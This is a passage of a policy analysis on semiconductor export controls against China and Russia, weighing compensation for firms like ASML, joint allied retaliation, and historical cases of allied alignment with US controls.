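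Direct compensation would be hard to justify to taxpayers. ASML made a net profit of €9.6 billion in 2025 and €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Replacing all the gross profit it earns in China would cost up to about €4.7 billion a year for an unknown number of years. Officials would also have to estimate what a company would have sold without the controls, and the company would have a strong incentive to overestimate.

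Compensating toolmakers would not protect other industries from any Chinese retaliation. The Nexperia dispute, for example, nearly closed the factories of the carmakers Volkswagen and Volvo. Tan proposes that allies promise to retaliate together. If China cut off supplies to one ally, all of them would restrict exports that China cannot easily replace, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. The United States and the EU each buy about 15 or 16 per cent of China's exports, so together they could do it serious harm. Tan also wants allies to invest jointly in assembling simple chips outside China, so that China can cut off fewer supplies.

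Joint retaliation would deter China only if every member were sure to take part, and Tan admits how difficult this would be. A German carmaker would have to accept losses over a Dutch or Japanese dispute with China. The United States would have to take part too, although in 2025 it settled its own dispute separately.

Customers may also need help. Benson and Linafelter warn that cutting off the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC would worsen a worldwide shortage of memory chips, whose prices rose about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. European data centres would pay more for memory, while Samsung and SK Hynix might sell theirs at higher prices. An offset based only on lost exports to China would not account for either effect.

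The case for an offset is strongest where a control costs one ally a great deal and benefits all of them. An offset would do less for governments that mainly object to Washington making the decision.

### What the cases can separate

Putting the main episodes side by side shows which conditions changed together.

| Episode | Cost to allies | Attack or war | American exemption on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
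| Technology for Russia, 2022 | Very low for chips, higher overall | Invasion of Ukraine | Yes | Close match within weeks |
| Chipmaking equipment for China, 2022–23 | High for a few companies | None | No | Partial match after 289 and 329 days |
| Quantum computers, 2024 | Very low | None | Yes, for buying American goods | Similar national lists |
| South Korean memory and equipment for China, since 2024 | High | None | Yes | No match |
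| Trade with China, 1952 | Low | War in Korea | No | Broad match, short of the American embargo |
| Soviet gas pipeline, 1982 | High | None, but martial law in Poland | No | Refusal |
| Russia, 2014 | Moderate | Annexation of Crimea, then MH17 | No | Limited EU measures two weeks after MH17 |

Cost has a separate effect on which controls a government adopts. Japan put quantum computers on its control list in 2024 but still has no general control on servicing chipmaking equipment in China. The government and the target were the same in both cases, and no invasion had taken place. The main alternative explanation is that Japanese law gives the government less power over services than over goods.

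A sudden attack also has an effect of its own, as the EU's response to MH17 shows. But none of these cases combines a major attack with controls as costly to a few companies as fully matching US controls on chipmaking equipment would be. The sanctions of early 2022 came closest in total cost, but they left out most of Russia's energy exports, the trade whose loss would have hurt Europe most. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the speed in 2022 came from the invasion and how much from the low cost of giving up Russian customers.

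South Korea's different responses in 2022 and since 2024 show that an exemption alone is not enough to win over an ally. Talks alone are not enough either, since months of them failed to win over the Dutch and Japanese before October 2022. Washington combined talks with an exemption in the Russia case, so it is unclear whether those talks would have succeeded without it.

Fear of retaliation is hard to separate from cost, since countries that sell a lot to China usually buy a lot from it too. The perceived purpose of the controls is also tied to threat, because a government that feels threatened by a country is more likely to see controls on it as a security measure than as protection for American companies.

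If the MATCH Act becomes law, it will add a useful case in which matching is costly, no one has been invaded, and allies face a firm deadline and an explicit threat of American control. If the Dutch and Japanese governments comply in time, American pressure will look much more effective than it did in South Korea. If they refuse, the invasion will look more important to the coalition's success in 2022, and the exemption will look less important.
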